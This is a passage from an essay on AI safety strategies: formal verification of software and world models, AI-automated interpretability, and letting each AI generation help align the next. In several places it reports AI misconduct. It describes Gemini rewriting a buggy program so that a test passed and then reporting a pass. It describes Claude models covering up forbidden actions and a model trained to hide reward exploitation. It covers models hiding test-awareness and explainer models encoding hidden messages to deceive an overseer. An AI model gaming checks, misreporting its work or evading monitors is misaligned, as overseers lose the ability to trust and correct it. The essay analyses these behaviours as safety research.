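For large systems, finding a proof becomes vastly harder than checking one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the Metamath system that is written in only 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. They also explain why AI might be good at the search. If a proof splits into two halves of length *n*, searching for each half separately involves about 2*ⁿ* + 2*ⁿ* candidates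 instead of 2²*ⁿ*. With *n* = 20, that is about two million instead of a trillion. Programmers already divide their work this way, and usually have an informal reason for thinking each piece of a program is correct.

### What one verified kernel cost

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Its developers completed a proof of its correctness in 2009. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives the kernel's size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, of which the proof covered 7,500 lines of C. The proof itself took 200,000 lines, all written by hand, and would make a stack of paper half a metre high. The whole project, including design and new tools, took about 25 person-years. The team thought it could do the job again in less than 10.

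The developers proved that the C code always follows a more abstract description of what the kernel should do. The project's paper, *seL4*, uses a fragment of C to show why such a proof is stronger than testing. If *x* is less than *y*, the fragment divides *x* by *y*, and otherwise it divides *y* by *x*. Two tests, one with *x* = 4 and *y* = 2 and the other with *x* = 8 and *y* = 16, run every line but miss that the program divides by zero when *x* is 0 and *y* is −1, or the other way round. Any tester would notice this in such a short fragment, but nobody can be sure of noticing every bug in a large program. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in seL4's C code before verification found another 144.

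At about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of code, a program of a million lines would need 27 million lines of proof. Writing them would take more than 3,000 person-years at the original pace and about 1,300 at the faster pace. These estimates are probably too low, because the team designed seL4 from scratch to be easy to verify and limited the proof to a single processor. Proofs also need maintenance as the code changes. The seL4 proofs had reached 500,000 lines by 2015 and now contain nearly a million, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

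The ratio of proof to code ranges from 5:1 for a system called Ironclad to 20:1 for seL4 in a table reproduced in microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), although the post's purpose is to warn that such comparisons mislead. Few customers will pay for this kind of work. In Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, a speaker recalls offering clients a project at "four times as much time and eight times as much money" and says most of them don't call back.

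Tegmark and Omohundro therefore argue that proofs can protect people from AGI only if AI supplies most of the labour.

### What AI had proved by late 2026

AI can now supply much of that labour, at least in mathematics. Earlier formal proofs of major theorems, in projects led by Thomas Hales, Peter Scholze and Terence Tao, needed teams of volunteers to fill in details (Computational Complexity, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to show that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up". Quanta Magazine reported that checking the proof in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

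In October, OpenAI released hundreds more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate answers to hard problems. The proof came with a Lean certificate, but almost nobody had understood any of the new proofs when Aaronson wrote about them the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the written proof read "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

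A still larger example came in November, when Levent Alpöge used an internal Anthropic model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof exists only in Lean, and he expects that people will take some time to digest it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that it runs to 17.4 million lines. That is 87 times the length of the original seL4 proof, although lines in different proof languages are only roughly comparable. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof, on the same day, that VP differs from VNP. This question is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking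 wine in my kitchen* that it has been a "warmup" to P versus NP since the late 1970s.

These results are good evidence for the central idea of the proof plan. People can learn that a theorem is true from an AI whose reasoning they haven't followed, and they can do so at a scale no human team could have managed by hand. But nobody has an agreed formal statement of what it means for a powerful AI to be safe, whereas mathematicians agree on how to state the Riemann hypothesis, and the statement takes only a few lines.

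Software lies somewhere between the two, since people can often state exactly what a program should do. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports tests of "vericoding", in which AI writes a program and its proof together. Models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools do part of the proving automatically, but on only 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of verifying existing programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Tegmark's team was also trying to build a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal. The benchmark figures date from November 2025, before the models that produced the autumn's mathematics, so they probably understate what AI can do now. However, they only measure success on set tasks whose specifications are already written.

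### Software, neural networks and the physical world

Proving something about a program is much easier than proving something about a neural network, and proving something about what happens in the physical world is harder still. Discussions of "provably safe AI" often don't distinguish between these three tasks.

There is good evidence that proofs work for ordinary software. The seL4 proof rules out whole classes of attack, such as those that write past the end of a block of memory. seL4's website also cites a study of compilers, which turn source code into machine code. The researchers spent about six years of processor time looking for errors in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, and found none of the wrong-code errors they had found in every other compiler they tested.

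A proof still depends on its assumptions. The seL4 team assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware were correct, and warned that the verification is "not an absolute guarantee". Attackers have broken into some verified systems through the physical properties of the chips they ran on. Still, attackers have far fewer places to look for flaws when they can no longer exploit 7,500 lines of code.

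Software proofs could do a lot for AI safety without any formal theory of human values. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time. Proofs of such properties could make it harder for someone to steal a dangerous model, or for the model to break out of the computers it runs on. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, von Hippel claims a similar scope for "scalable formal oversight", saying that it solves some of the safety problems AI poses and that no better solution to those is known.

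Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small neural network, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. The parameters are also floating-point numbers, which computers round at every step. A proof that treats them as exact real numbers is simpler, but it is about a different system from the one that runs.

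Tegmark and Omohundro largely accept this, and they propose to avoid deploying neural networks. A network would learn a task, and AI would then rewrite what it had learned as ordinary code that a verifier can handle. The network might do the rewriting itself, much as a physicist can write down the laws of motion. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that this may take intelligence at or above the level of AGI. In that case, the method might become available only after AGI exists, which some researchers think is too late. Alternatively, a second AI could study the network's internal workings and extract the algorithms, but this would depend on progress in interpretability.

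It's unclear how much of a network's knowledge anyone could extract. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who can program a rocket-steering algorithm but couldn't program the way they recognise their own mother. Tegmark conjectures that the extractable share grows with intelligence, so more capable systems would be easier to convert. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will ever match machine learning at the things machine learning does best. If that's right, people will keep using some networks because they work better, and will need another way to make them safe.

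Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified tools would remain just tools. Someone could write a short loop of code that asks a tool which action would be best, sends the answer to a robot, and repeats. This would turn the tool into an agent, and the original proof might not cover what the agent does.

### Does the world model only move the problem?

In Guaranteed Safe AI, the verifier checks each proposed action against the world model before the AI may carry it out, so nobody has to prove anything about the network's billions of parameters. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. They might do better to spend that time working on the threats directly.

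Andrew Dickson makes a similar objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes several times. Dickson's best example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a formal guarantee that the onboard software would run correctly, but no guarantee that the craft would land, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software. Dickson also argues that predicting physical outcomes requires detailed data about the starting conditions, and nobody has such data for something like a human body. On this view, people may at best get guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

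The oil heater shows what Dickson is worried about. If dirt on the temperature sensor makes it read 10 degrees low, oil at 100 degrees shows as 90, so the controller turns the heater on and the oil can reach 105. The proof is still valid, but only for a tank with an accurate sensor.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* agrees that every guarantee is about a model, but replies that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can be a sound overapproximation, meaning a model that allows for everything the real system could do and perhaps some things it couldn't. The heater's model already does this by assuming only that the oil's temperature rises by "at most" 5 degrees in a minute. To allow for a sensor that may read up to 10 degrees low, the engineers could lower the switching point from 90 to 80. The true temperature would then be at most 90 whenever the heater came on, and the original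 argument would still hold.

This is a good answer for oil tanks, where caution lost the engineers 10 degrees of useful heat, but for other subjects caution can rule out far more. If a model of how people respond to a chatbot's advice allows for every possible response, it has to include the harmful ones, and almost no advice would pass. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model people this way, by listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. The set must be wide enough to include whatever people might actually do, and narrow enough to let the AI do something useful. Nobody knows whether such a set exists for people.

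Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. An AI that could take control from people would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. If it can predict the world well enough to do that, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI might need only one plan that works, and could correct its mistakes along the way, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover every action the AI might take. The AI's world model might also be a network that nobody can read, which would put it near the bottom of their scale.

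Another option is to limit guarantees to a short time. If the world model has at most probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds with probability at least (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*. With *ε* at one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Developers could therefore approve an AI for a short period and shut it down unless the verifier approves it again.

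A related design pairs the advanced AI with a simple, cautious backup controller. The verifier only has to show that for the next couple of steps the backup could still bring the system back to safety, not that the AI will behave safely forever. A monitor also compares what happens with what the model predicted, and hands control to the backup if the two diverge. This would suit a drone that can always land, but it is less useful for an AI that gives political advice or designs a molecule, because the harm may come months later and the backup has nothing to switch off.

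The formula also doesn't show how hard *ε* is to estimate. Engineers can estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, but a capable AI looking for ways to reach its goal may end up in the cases where the model is wrong, because those are where forbidden results look permissible. A failure rate of one in a thousand in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to the rate during such a search.

The critics' case is strongest against the most ambitious proposals. *Provably safe systems* describes biochemical AI that would produce only designs "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more modest goal, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Engineers might manage that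 with a good list of pathogens and a secure machine, but it would not block new ones.

The published reply relies heavily on the expectation that AI will help people build better world models faster. It accepts that people have verified only fairly simple systems, and with a great deal of labour. The circularity question therefore arises again, this time about the AI that helps build the models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the AI that searches for proofs could be quite safe, because developers could train it only on mathematics and computer science and let it interact only with a theorem prover. But an AI with such limited training couldn't write a model of a hospital or a stock market. The AI that helps with world models has to know about the world, and no 300-line program can check whether its model is true.

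### Proving the wrong thing

Even with a perfect world model, someone would still have to specify what people want. Dalrymple and colleagues take "harm" as their example. Whether a piece of advice is harmful can depend on almost anything, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler, easily measured substitute may track harm well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once an AI optimises for the substitute, an effect known as Goodhart's law. The researchers correctly point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the AI should aim for. But a proof makes an error in that statement easier to overlook, because everything derived from the statement is certified.

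The translation into formal language can also go wrong when everyone agrees about what they want. Suppose the heater's engineers ask an AI to prove in Lean that the oil never exceeds 100 degrees. The AI defines the safety margin as 100 minus the temperature and proves that the margin is never below zero. The theorem looks right, but it doesn't limit the temperature if the AI has represented temperatures as natural numbers, which have no negatives. Natural-number subtraction in Lean stops at zero, so 100 − 105 equals 0, and the theorem holds even for a heater that never turns off. Lean correctly accepts the proof because the theorem is true, even though it isn't what the engineers wanted to prove.

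*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay by people who work on formal verification, describes several real versions of this problem. A definition may make a theorem trivial, for instance by assuming that a program always finishes when it might run forever. An AI may also replace a complicated program with a simpler one and prove that correct instead. The essay also describes giving an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asking for a test. Gemini rewrote the part containing the bugs that the test was meant to catch, ran the test on the fixed program and reported a pass.

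Proof systems can themselves accept false proofs. ACL2, an older system, lets users vouch for code it hasn't checked, and the essay uses this feature to "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. Agda had 9 open and 74 closed reports of ways to prove a falsehood, and Lean has also had a soundness bug, an error that could let a false proof through. A small checker reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, and large everyday systems such as Lean surround their core checker with many convenience features that an AI might exploit.

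The same caution applies to this year's mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examines the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with Lean code. OpenAI has retracted three because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code, which is some evidence that the checking works. But the post argues that AI-written Lean code should be tested further before people rely on it, and that in many cases nobody had yet done this systematically. Such testing is manageable for a famous theorem, since experts can compare a short formal statement with the one in the textbooks.

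Software often has no textbook to check a formal statement against. People can write the main theorem themselves, as one commenter on the theorem-proving essay usually does, so that any mistakes in it are honest ones. They can also run the original program and its formal version on the same inputs and look for differences. Lean now has a checking tool meant to withstand deliberate attempts to fool it. These methods work best when the statement is short. A statement about a nuclear reactor's controller might have to describe the compiler, the chip and how the reactor's temperature changes, and reviewing it could then be as hard as reviewing the controller.

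Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI for this review too. It could criticise a proposed specification, or find situations where two candidate specifications give different answers and ask people which they meant. An engineer who saw that the heater's formal statement counts 105 degrees as safe would notice the mistake without reading any Lean. But an AI could deliberately hide the mistake by showing the engineer other cases.

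## The case for AI-completed interpretability

A neural network may be too large to prove much about, but people can still look inside it and try to work out its goals. Interpretability researchers have explained some parts of large models this way. A frontier model has far too many parts for people to explain by hand, so supporters of the interpretability plan want AI to do most of the explaining. People would then use the explanations to check whether a model is scheming before they rely on it.

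*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* sets out an early version of the idea. Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, thought its most important use would be to give developers a "mulligan", or a second chance. Before deploying an AI, they would examine it with every tool they had, and if it had learned something dangerous, they would discard it and train another. According to the essay, this works as long as the AI isn't trying to deceive the tools. A plan for catching scheming AIs has to work even when the AI is trying to deceive them.

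A scheming model can give whatever answers its developers want to hear, but disguising the computation that produces those answers should be harder. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares trying to detect deception by talking to a model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but it isn't reliable. Carlsmith thinks interpretability could also help in automating alignment research. People who can't judge a piece of research directly may still be able to learn what sort of system produced it, and whether that system's good behaviour on work they can check will carry over to work they can't.

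### What "mature" would mean

Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) distinguishes best-case from worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means understanding what a particular part of a model does, and researchers may choose a part they have some hope of understanding. Worst-case transparency means determining whether something, such as a plan to deceive the model's developers, exists anywhere in the model. This requires researchers to account for the whole model, because a hidden aim could be in any part they haven't explained.

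Hubinger numbers eight levels of progress, roughly from easiest to hardest:

| What the tools can explain | In the trained model | As training shapes it | Even after training against the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen parts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The whole model, if it isn't deceptive | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| The whole model, even if it is deceptive | 7 | 7 | 8 |

The last column matters because developers will want to fix what they find. Suppose a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and developers train the model until the tool no longer shows this. The training may have removed the interest, or taught the model to represent it in a way the tool misses. Only a tool at level 3, 6 or 8 would let developers assume that the interest is gone.

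Hubinger uses "deceptive model" to mean a schemer, a model that plays along with its training because it understands how training works. Such a model could evade inspection simply by rarely thinking about deception, or by resolving to behave well until something very strange happens and only then reconsidering. It wouldn't need to know how its own activations encode its thoughts, just as a person might learn to beat a brain scanner without knowing much neuroscience. Hubinger suspects that people have a chance of reading a deceptive model only if they watch it form, when they could see it planning to hide. This is why both kinds of tool are at level 7.

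Level 4 is therefore less reassuring than it seems. Its tools would work on any model that isn't hiding anything, but people couldn't tell whether a given model was hiding something, so a clean result could come from either a harmless model or one that is good at evasion.

By this standard, interpretability is mature at level 7, when it can show what a frontier model is aiming at even if the model tries to prevent this. Level 6 might also be enough, and Hubinger calls it the tipping point at which solving alignment starts to look achievable. Developers could use level 6 tools to keep a model from ever acquiring something that deception requires, such as the habit of planning far ahead. This would work only if deception does require it, and Hubinger notes that a model with short plans might still cooperate with later versions of itself and so behave like one with long plans.

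Hubinger thinks the only obstacle to level 1 is the amount of work, which more researchers or more automation could do. The higher levels seem to need new ideas as well, so an AI workforce that only repeated today's methods faster would finish level 1 but might get stuck soon afterwards.

### Features and circuits

A language model represents each piece of text it reads as long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through many layers. Each number comes from one artificial neuron, so researchers began by studying individual neurons. In image models, they found some that respond to wheels and others that respond to cars, more strongly when there are wheels underneath. Most neurons in language models, however, respond to many unrelated things.

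The main reason is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons. For example, a model with two neurons could represent cats as (1, 0), law as (−0.5, 0.87) and rain as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron is involved in all three concepts, so it is hard to interpret on its own, but someone who knew the patterns would recognize (−0.5, 0.87) as law. Superposition works only when few concepts are active at once. If a text involved all three concepts equally, their patterns would add up to (0, 0), as if none were present.

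A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that searches for these patterns. In its simplest form, it turns a list of activations *x* into a longer list of features, *f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then tries to rebuild the original list as *x̂* = *Df*. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and *D* to make

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*

as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. The number *λ* sets the balance between them. If all goes well, each feature matches one concept that a person could name. The reconstruction is never perfect, though, and whatever it leaves out goes unexplained.

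According to Amodei, Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, including one for musical genres that express discontent. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When they turned up the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be about 3% of them.

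Circuits connect features into steps. When Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested this by replacing the model's representation of Texas with that of California, and the model answered Sacramento. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

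Newer methods are designed to read such intermediate steps more directly. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from 2026, uses a single translation to turn a middle layer's activations into words. The translation is computed from derivatives, which measure how a small change in the layer would affect what comes later, averaged over many positions in many texts. Some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations, computes a translation for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This version reveals the intermediate ideas in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

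### Having AI write the explanations

AI is supposed to relieve a shortage of human labour in interpretability. A person who spent ten minutes on each of Claude 3 Sonnet's 30 million features would need 2,500 working years to finish. At the same rate, a billion features would take more than 80,000.

The first well-known attempt was OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The researchers showed GPT-4 some text, along with how strongly one neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 responded to each word, and asked it for a short explanation of those responses. They then gave GPT-4 only the explanation and had it predict the neuron's responses to other text. An explanation scored higher the closer these predictions were to the real responses. The researchers repeated this for all 307,200 of GPT-2's neurons.

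The vast majority of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly. It wrote explanations scoring at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one per cent of the total, and most of those neurons weren't very interesting. Scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations. More capable models wrote better explanations, though GPT-4 still did worse than people. The method also worked less well when the neurons being explained came from larger models.

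That experiment studied single neurons, which are a poor unit to interpret because of superposition. Researchers have since applied the same idea to features, and Anthropic used AI to label the ones it found in Claude. AI has also become much more capable. Willison (2026) describes *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which Takehi, Teoh and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra can interpret and even modify a network from its raw parameters, written out as text. Willison got a much smaller model to do the same on a laptop. The networks have to be small enough to write out in a prompt, so this is still far from interpreting a frontier model, but nobody was asking GPT-4 to do this in 2023.

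A high prediction score does not show that an explanation is complete. Bills and colleagues point out that their explanations describe what a neuron responds to, not what effect it has. A neuron that responds to full stops might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. An explanation can also fit ordinary text and fail on unusual text. For example, a feature might respond to contract law and also, once in a billion words, to evidence that nobody is watching. The explanation "contract law" would score almost perfectly but miss the rare case, which is the one that matters for safety.

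Researchers can learn more by intervening, which means changing the part in question and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it got them all right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, or 62 questions. They traced the fall to features that detect harm, which interact with a "refusal" feature to stop the model from attending to the correct option. Turning down the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%, or 120 questions.

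This is strong evidence for the explanation, because a wrong one would be unlikely to restore 58 answers. But it is still best-case transparency, because the researchers chose a behaviour that was easy to trigger and measure, then looked for its cause. An intervention can't test an explanation for a situation nobody has thought to create.

### Audits of models with planted goals

Researchers test whether interpretability can detect an undisclosed objective by training one into a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, trick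 questions and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

The result is evidence that access to a model's internals helps, but the successful teams could also search the training data, which included documents about the flaws the model had learned to exploit. A goal that arose by accident would have no such documents. The model also wasn't trying to defeat interpretability tools, so the audit doesn't reach Hubinger's level 7.

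AI agents have begun to run these audits. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the same kind of problem and tools that included a model's features. Under realistic conditions, it found the underlying cause in 13% of attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. These agents ran on models from mid-2025, so current ones would probably do better. Agents are also cheap enough to audit every version of a model, unlike human teams.

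Interpretability has also exposed a fault in an audit of a model intended for release. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found the pattern of activations that represented "this is an evaluation" and subtracted it. The rate then rose to about 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025). The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true figure may have been higher. The researchers didn't need a complete explanation of the model to do this.

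### The 2027 target and its critics

Amodei describes the long-term goal as an "MRI for AI", a scan that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. In April 2025, he wrote that he would "bet strongly" that this would exist within five to ten years, but he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By those dates, the scan might come several years too late. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of that time to work on interpretability.

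Anthropic set a nearer-term goal, that interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is a lower standard than maturity, because a tool could detect most problems and still miss scheming, which scheming models try to hide.

Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once thought the field offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues that people hold ordinary tests to a high standard but don't hold interpretability to the same one. Tools such as sparse autoencoders miss things. Models also seem to contain a long tail of odd rules and special cases alongside their tidier structure. Most of all, proving that something is absent is very hard. If researchers find no deception, they may not have looked in the right place, and nobody knows whether they would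 need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to rule it out.

One reader of the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get round this by building and running a system from only that part, leaving out the 0.1% where deception might be. Another reader replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered. Nanda thought the idea might help under a strict enough definition of "understand", but doubted that anyone could get that far. The rebuilt system would also still have to be capable enough to be useful, and nobody knows how much of a model's ability lies in the part left out.

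Nanda's pessimism is about research by people. He writes in the post that he can't reason well about what thousands of years of work by AI researchers might achieve, and that such work could lead to unexpected breakthroughs. He therefore doesn't rule out having AI complete interpretability. But if he had such a workforce, he would expect to assign it to overseeing and controlling AI before interpretability.

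In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had given up "the ambitious goal of complete reverse-engineering". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls that goal "far out of reach", though perhaps not impossible. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved how accurately they reconstructed activations, but it couldn't tell how useful the improvement was. It learned more from practical tasks. For example, its prediction that a detector built from features would work better on unfamiliar text turned out to be mostly false. The team now starts from a safety problem, picks a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest method first.

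Some people think this gives up too much. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* calls the new approach appealing but "quietly broken", and criticises the habit of judging research by a chosen measure of usefulness. A commenter on the DeepMind post complained that researchers in whole areas of AI safety no longer even aim for something that could solve misalignment, and doubted that Newton or Darwin could have named the practical benefit of their work in advance. The objection has some force here, because practical tasks such as suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested don't obviously add up to worst-case transparency. Yet DeepMind's experience with autoencoders suggests that a team can spend a long time on the larger goal without knowing whether it is getting closer.

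Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the company's team used to focus mainly on breaking models down completely into parts people can understand. Over the past year, it has shifted substantially towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Recent Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team has worked hard to find out why.

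The other reason for the shift is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. In 2025, Nanda thought monitoring this reasoning was an easier way to catch bad behaviour than interpretability. One reader of his post warned that future models might reason in ways people couldn't observe. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The need for interpretability has therefore grown while the companies have made their plans for it more modest.

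The deadline hasn't passed, but the target looks unlikely to be met in any strong sense. Much of the recent work explains misbehaviour that has already happened, whereas the scan was supposed to reveal it beforehand. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It draws on several kinds of evidence, including experience with earlier models, details of how the company trained these ones, and an alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, a problem that a finished scan would solve.

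Commercial interest continued in 2026, when OpenAI discussed acquiring or working with Goodfire, an interpretability startup. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work there. Cammarata had the initial idea for the 2023 experiment with GPT-4.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

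The argument over 99.9% is hard to settle partly because there is no agreed way to measure how much of a model we understand. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) suggests using an explanation of a model to prove that the model reaches a certain accuracy. If the explanation is good, the proof can be short and the guaranteed accuracy close to the model's real accuracy.

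Researchers trained very small networks to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. Someone who understands nothing about the network can still prove how accurate it is by trying them all. Someone who has worked out that the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it can write a proof that checks thousands of table entries instead of millions of inputs. Most of the relevant information is in two 64-by-64 tables, one showing how much attention each number attracts and the other showing what the network outputs when it attends to that number.

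Researchers tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs required more understanding of how the networks worked, and among proofs of similar length, more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. A proof built on an explanation that merely sounds convincing will fail or guarantee very little.

Unexplained parts of a network make it hard to prove useful guarantees about its behavior. Suppose 1,000 small effects might each shift the network's output by up to 0.01 in either direction. If they are random, they mostly cancel and the total is around 0.3. But a proof has to cover the case where they all shift the output in the same direction, for a total of 10, which may make the guarantee worthless. In a large model, these unexplained effects would add up across many layers.

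Researchers have applied the method to a few other small networks. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs to combine. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. That is a success by a hard standard, but a frontier model is many orders of magnitude larger. Developers would also need a specification of what to prove, and there is no agreed specification for "this model isn't scheming".

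AI could help find the explanations and write the proofs and, as with software, people wouldn't have to trust the AI. Nobody yet knows whether large models have enough structure for short proofs to exist.

### When the explainer is wrong or lying

Until such proofs work on large models, people will have to rely on another AI's explanations in ordinary language. There would be tens of millions of these, so nobody could read more than a sample. Honest mistakes in them do less damage if they are random than if they are systematic, because several features usually take part in any important behaviour, and random mistakes will leave some of those features correctly labelled. An explainer might make a systematic mistake by describing every unfamiliar concept as the nearest familiar one. Bills and colleagues expected their method to miss concepts that people have no words for, among others.

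A scheming explainer, the model that labels another model's features, could mislabel some of them on purpose. It might be a copy of the model under study, or a similar model with similar aims, and it would need to mislabel only the few features that would reveal the scheming. Scoring each label by how well it predicts the feature's responses should make this harder, because a false label should predict them badly. But another model makes the predictions, and it might cooperate with the explainer.

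*Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (Lermen, Dziemian and colleagues, 2025) showed that language models can deceive an overseer model when they explain features. The models wrote innocent-looking explanations with hidden information encoded in the text. The model making the predictions could decode this information, so the explanations scored about as well as honest ones, and the overseer didn't notice the deception. The experiment tested whether such deception was possible, so it doesn't show how often a model would attempt it unprompted.

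Developers can make such cooperation difficult. They could take the predicting model from a different company, or have it reword each explanation first, which would probably destroy a hidden code. They could mix in features whose meaning they already know and check whether the explainer labels them correctly. They could also turn a feature up and watch how the model's behavior changes. If turning up a feature labelled "polite phrasing" makes the model start copying files to an outside server, the label is wrong. None of these tests depends on the explainer's good intentions, though a scheming explainer that could tell which features the developers already knew might label those correctly and lie about others.

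The simplest precaution is to use an older, weaker model as the explainer, one that developers have good reason to think isn't scheming. This makes the explanations less accurate. More capable models wrote better explanations in the 2023 experiment, and a weak explainer may not recognise a stronger model's most sophisticated concepts, which are likely to include any plan to deceive.

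## The case for letting each AI generation help align the next

A model that developers have good reason to trust may be too weak to explain the newest model, but it might be able to explain the model one step above it. Developers would then have grounds to trust that second model and could use it to examine a third. Bootstrapping extends this idea from interpretability to all of alignment research, and its supporters think it could lead to any of the tools described so far. AI that people trust with a month of neuroscience might help them build AI they can trust with the decades of neuroscience that emulation needs. AI that can prove simple programs correct might help secure the computers that run its more capable successor. Supporters don't have to decide in advance which tool to aim for, because they expect the AIs doing the research to help find out.

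### From Leike's proposal to the companies' plans

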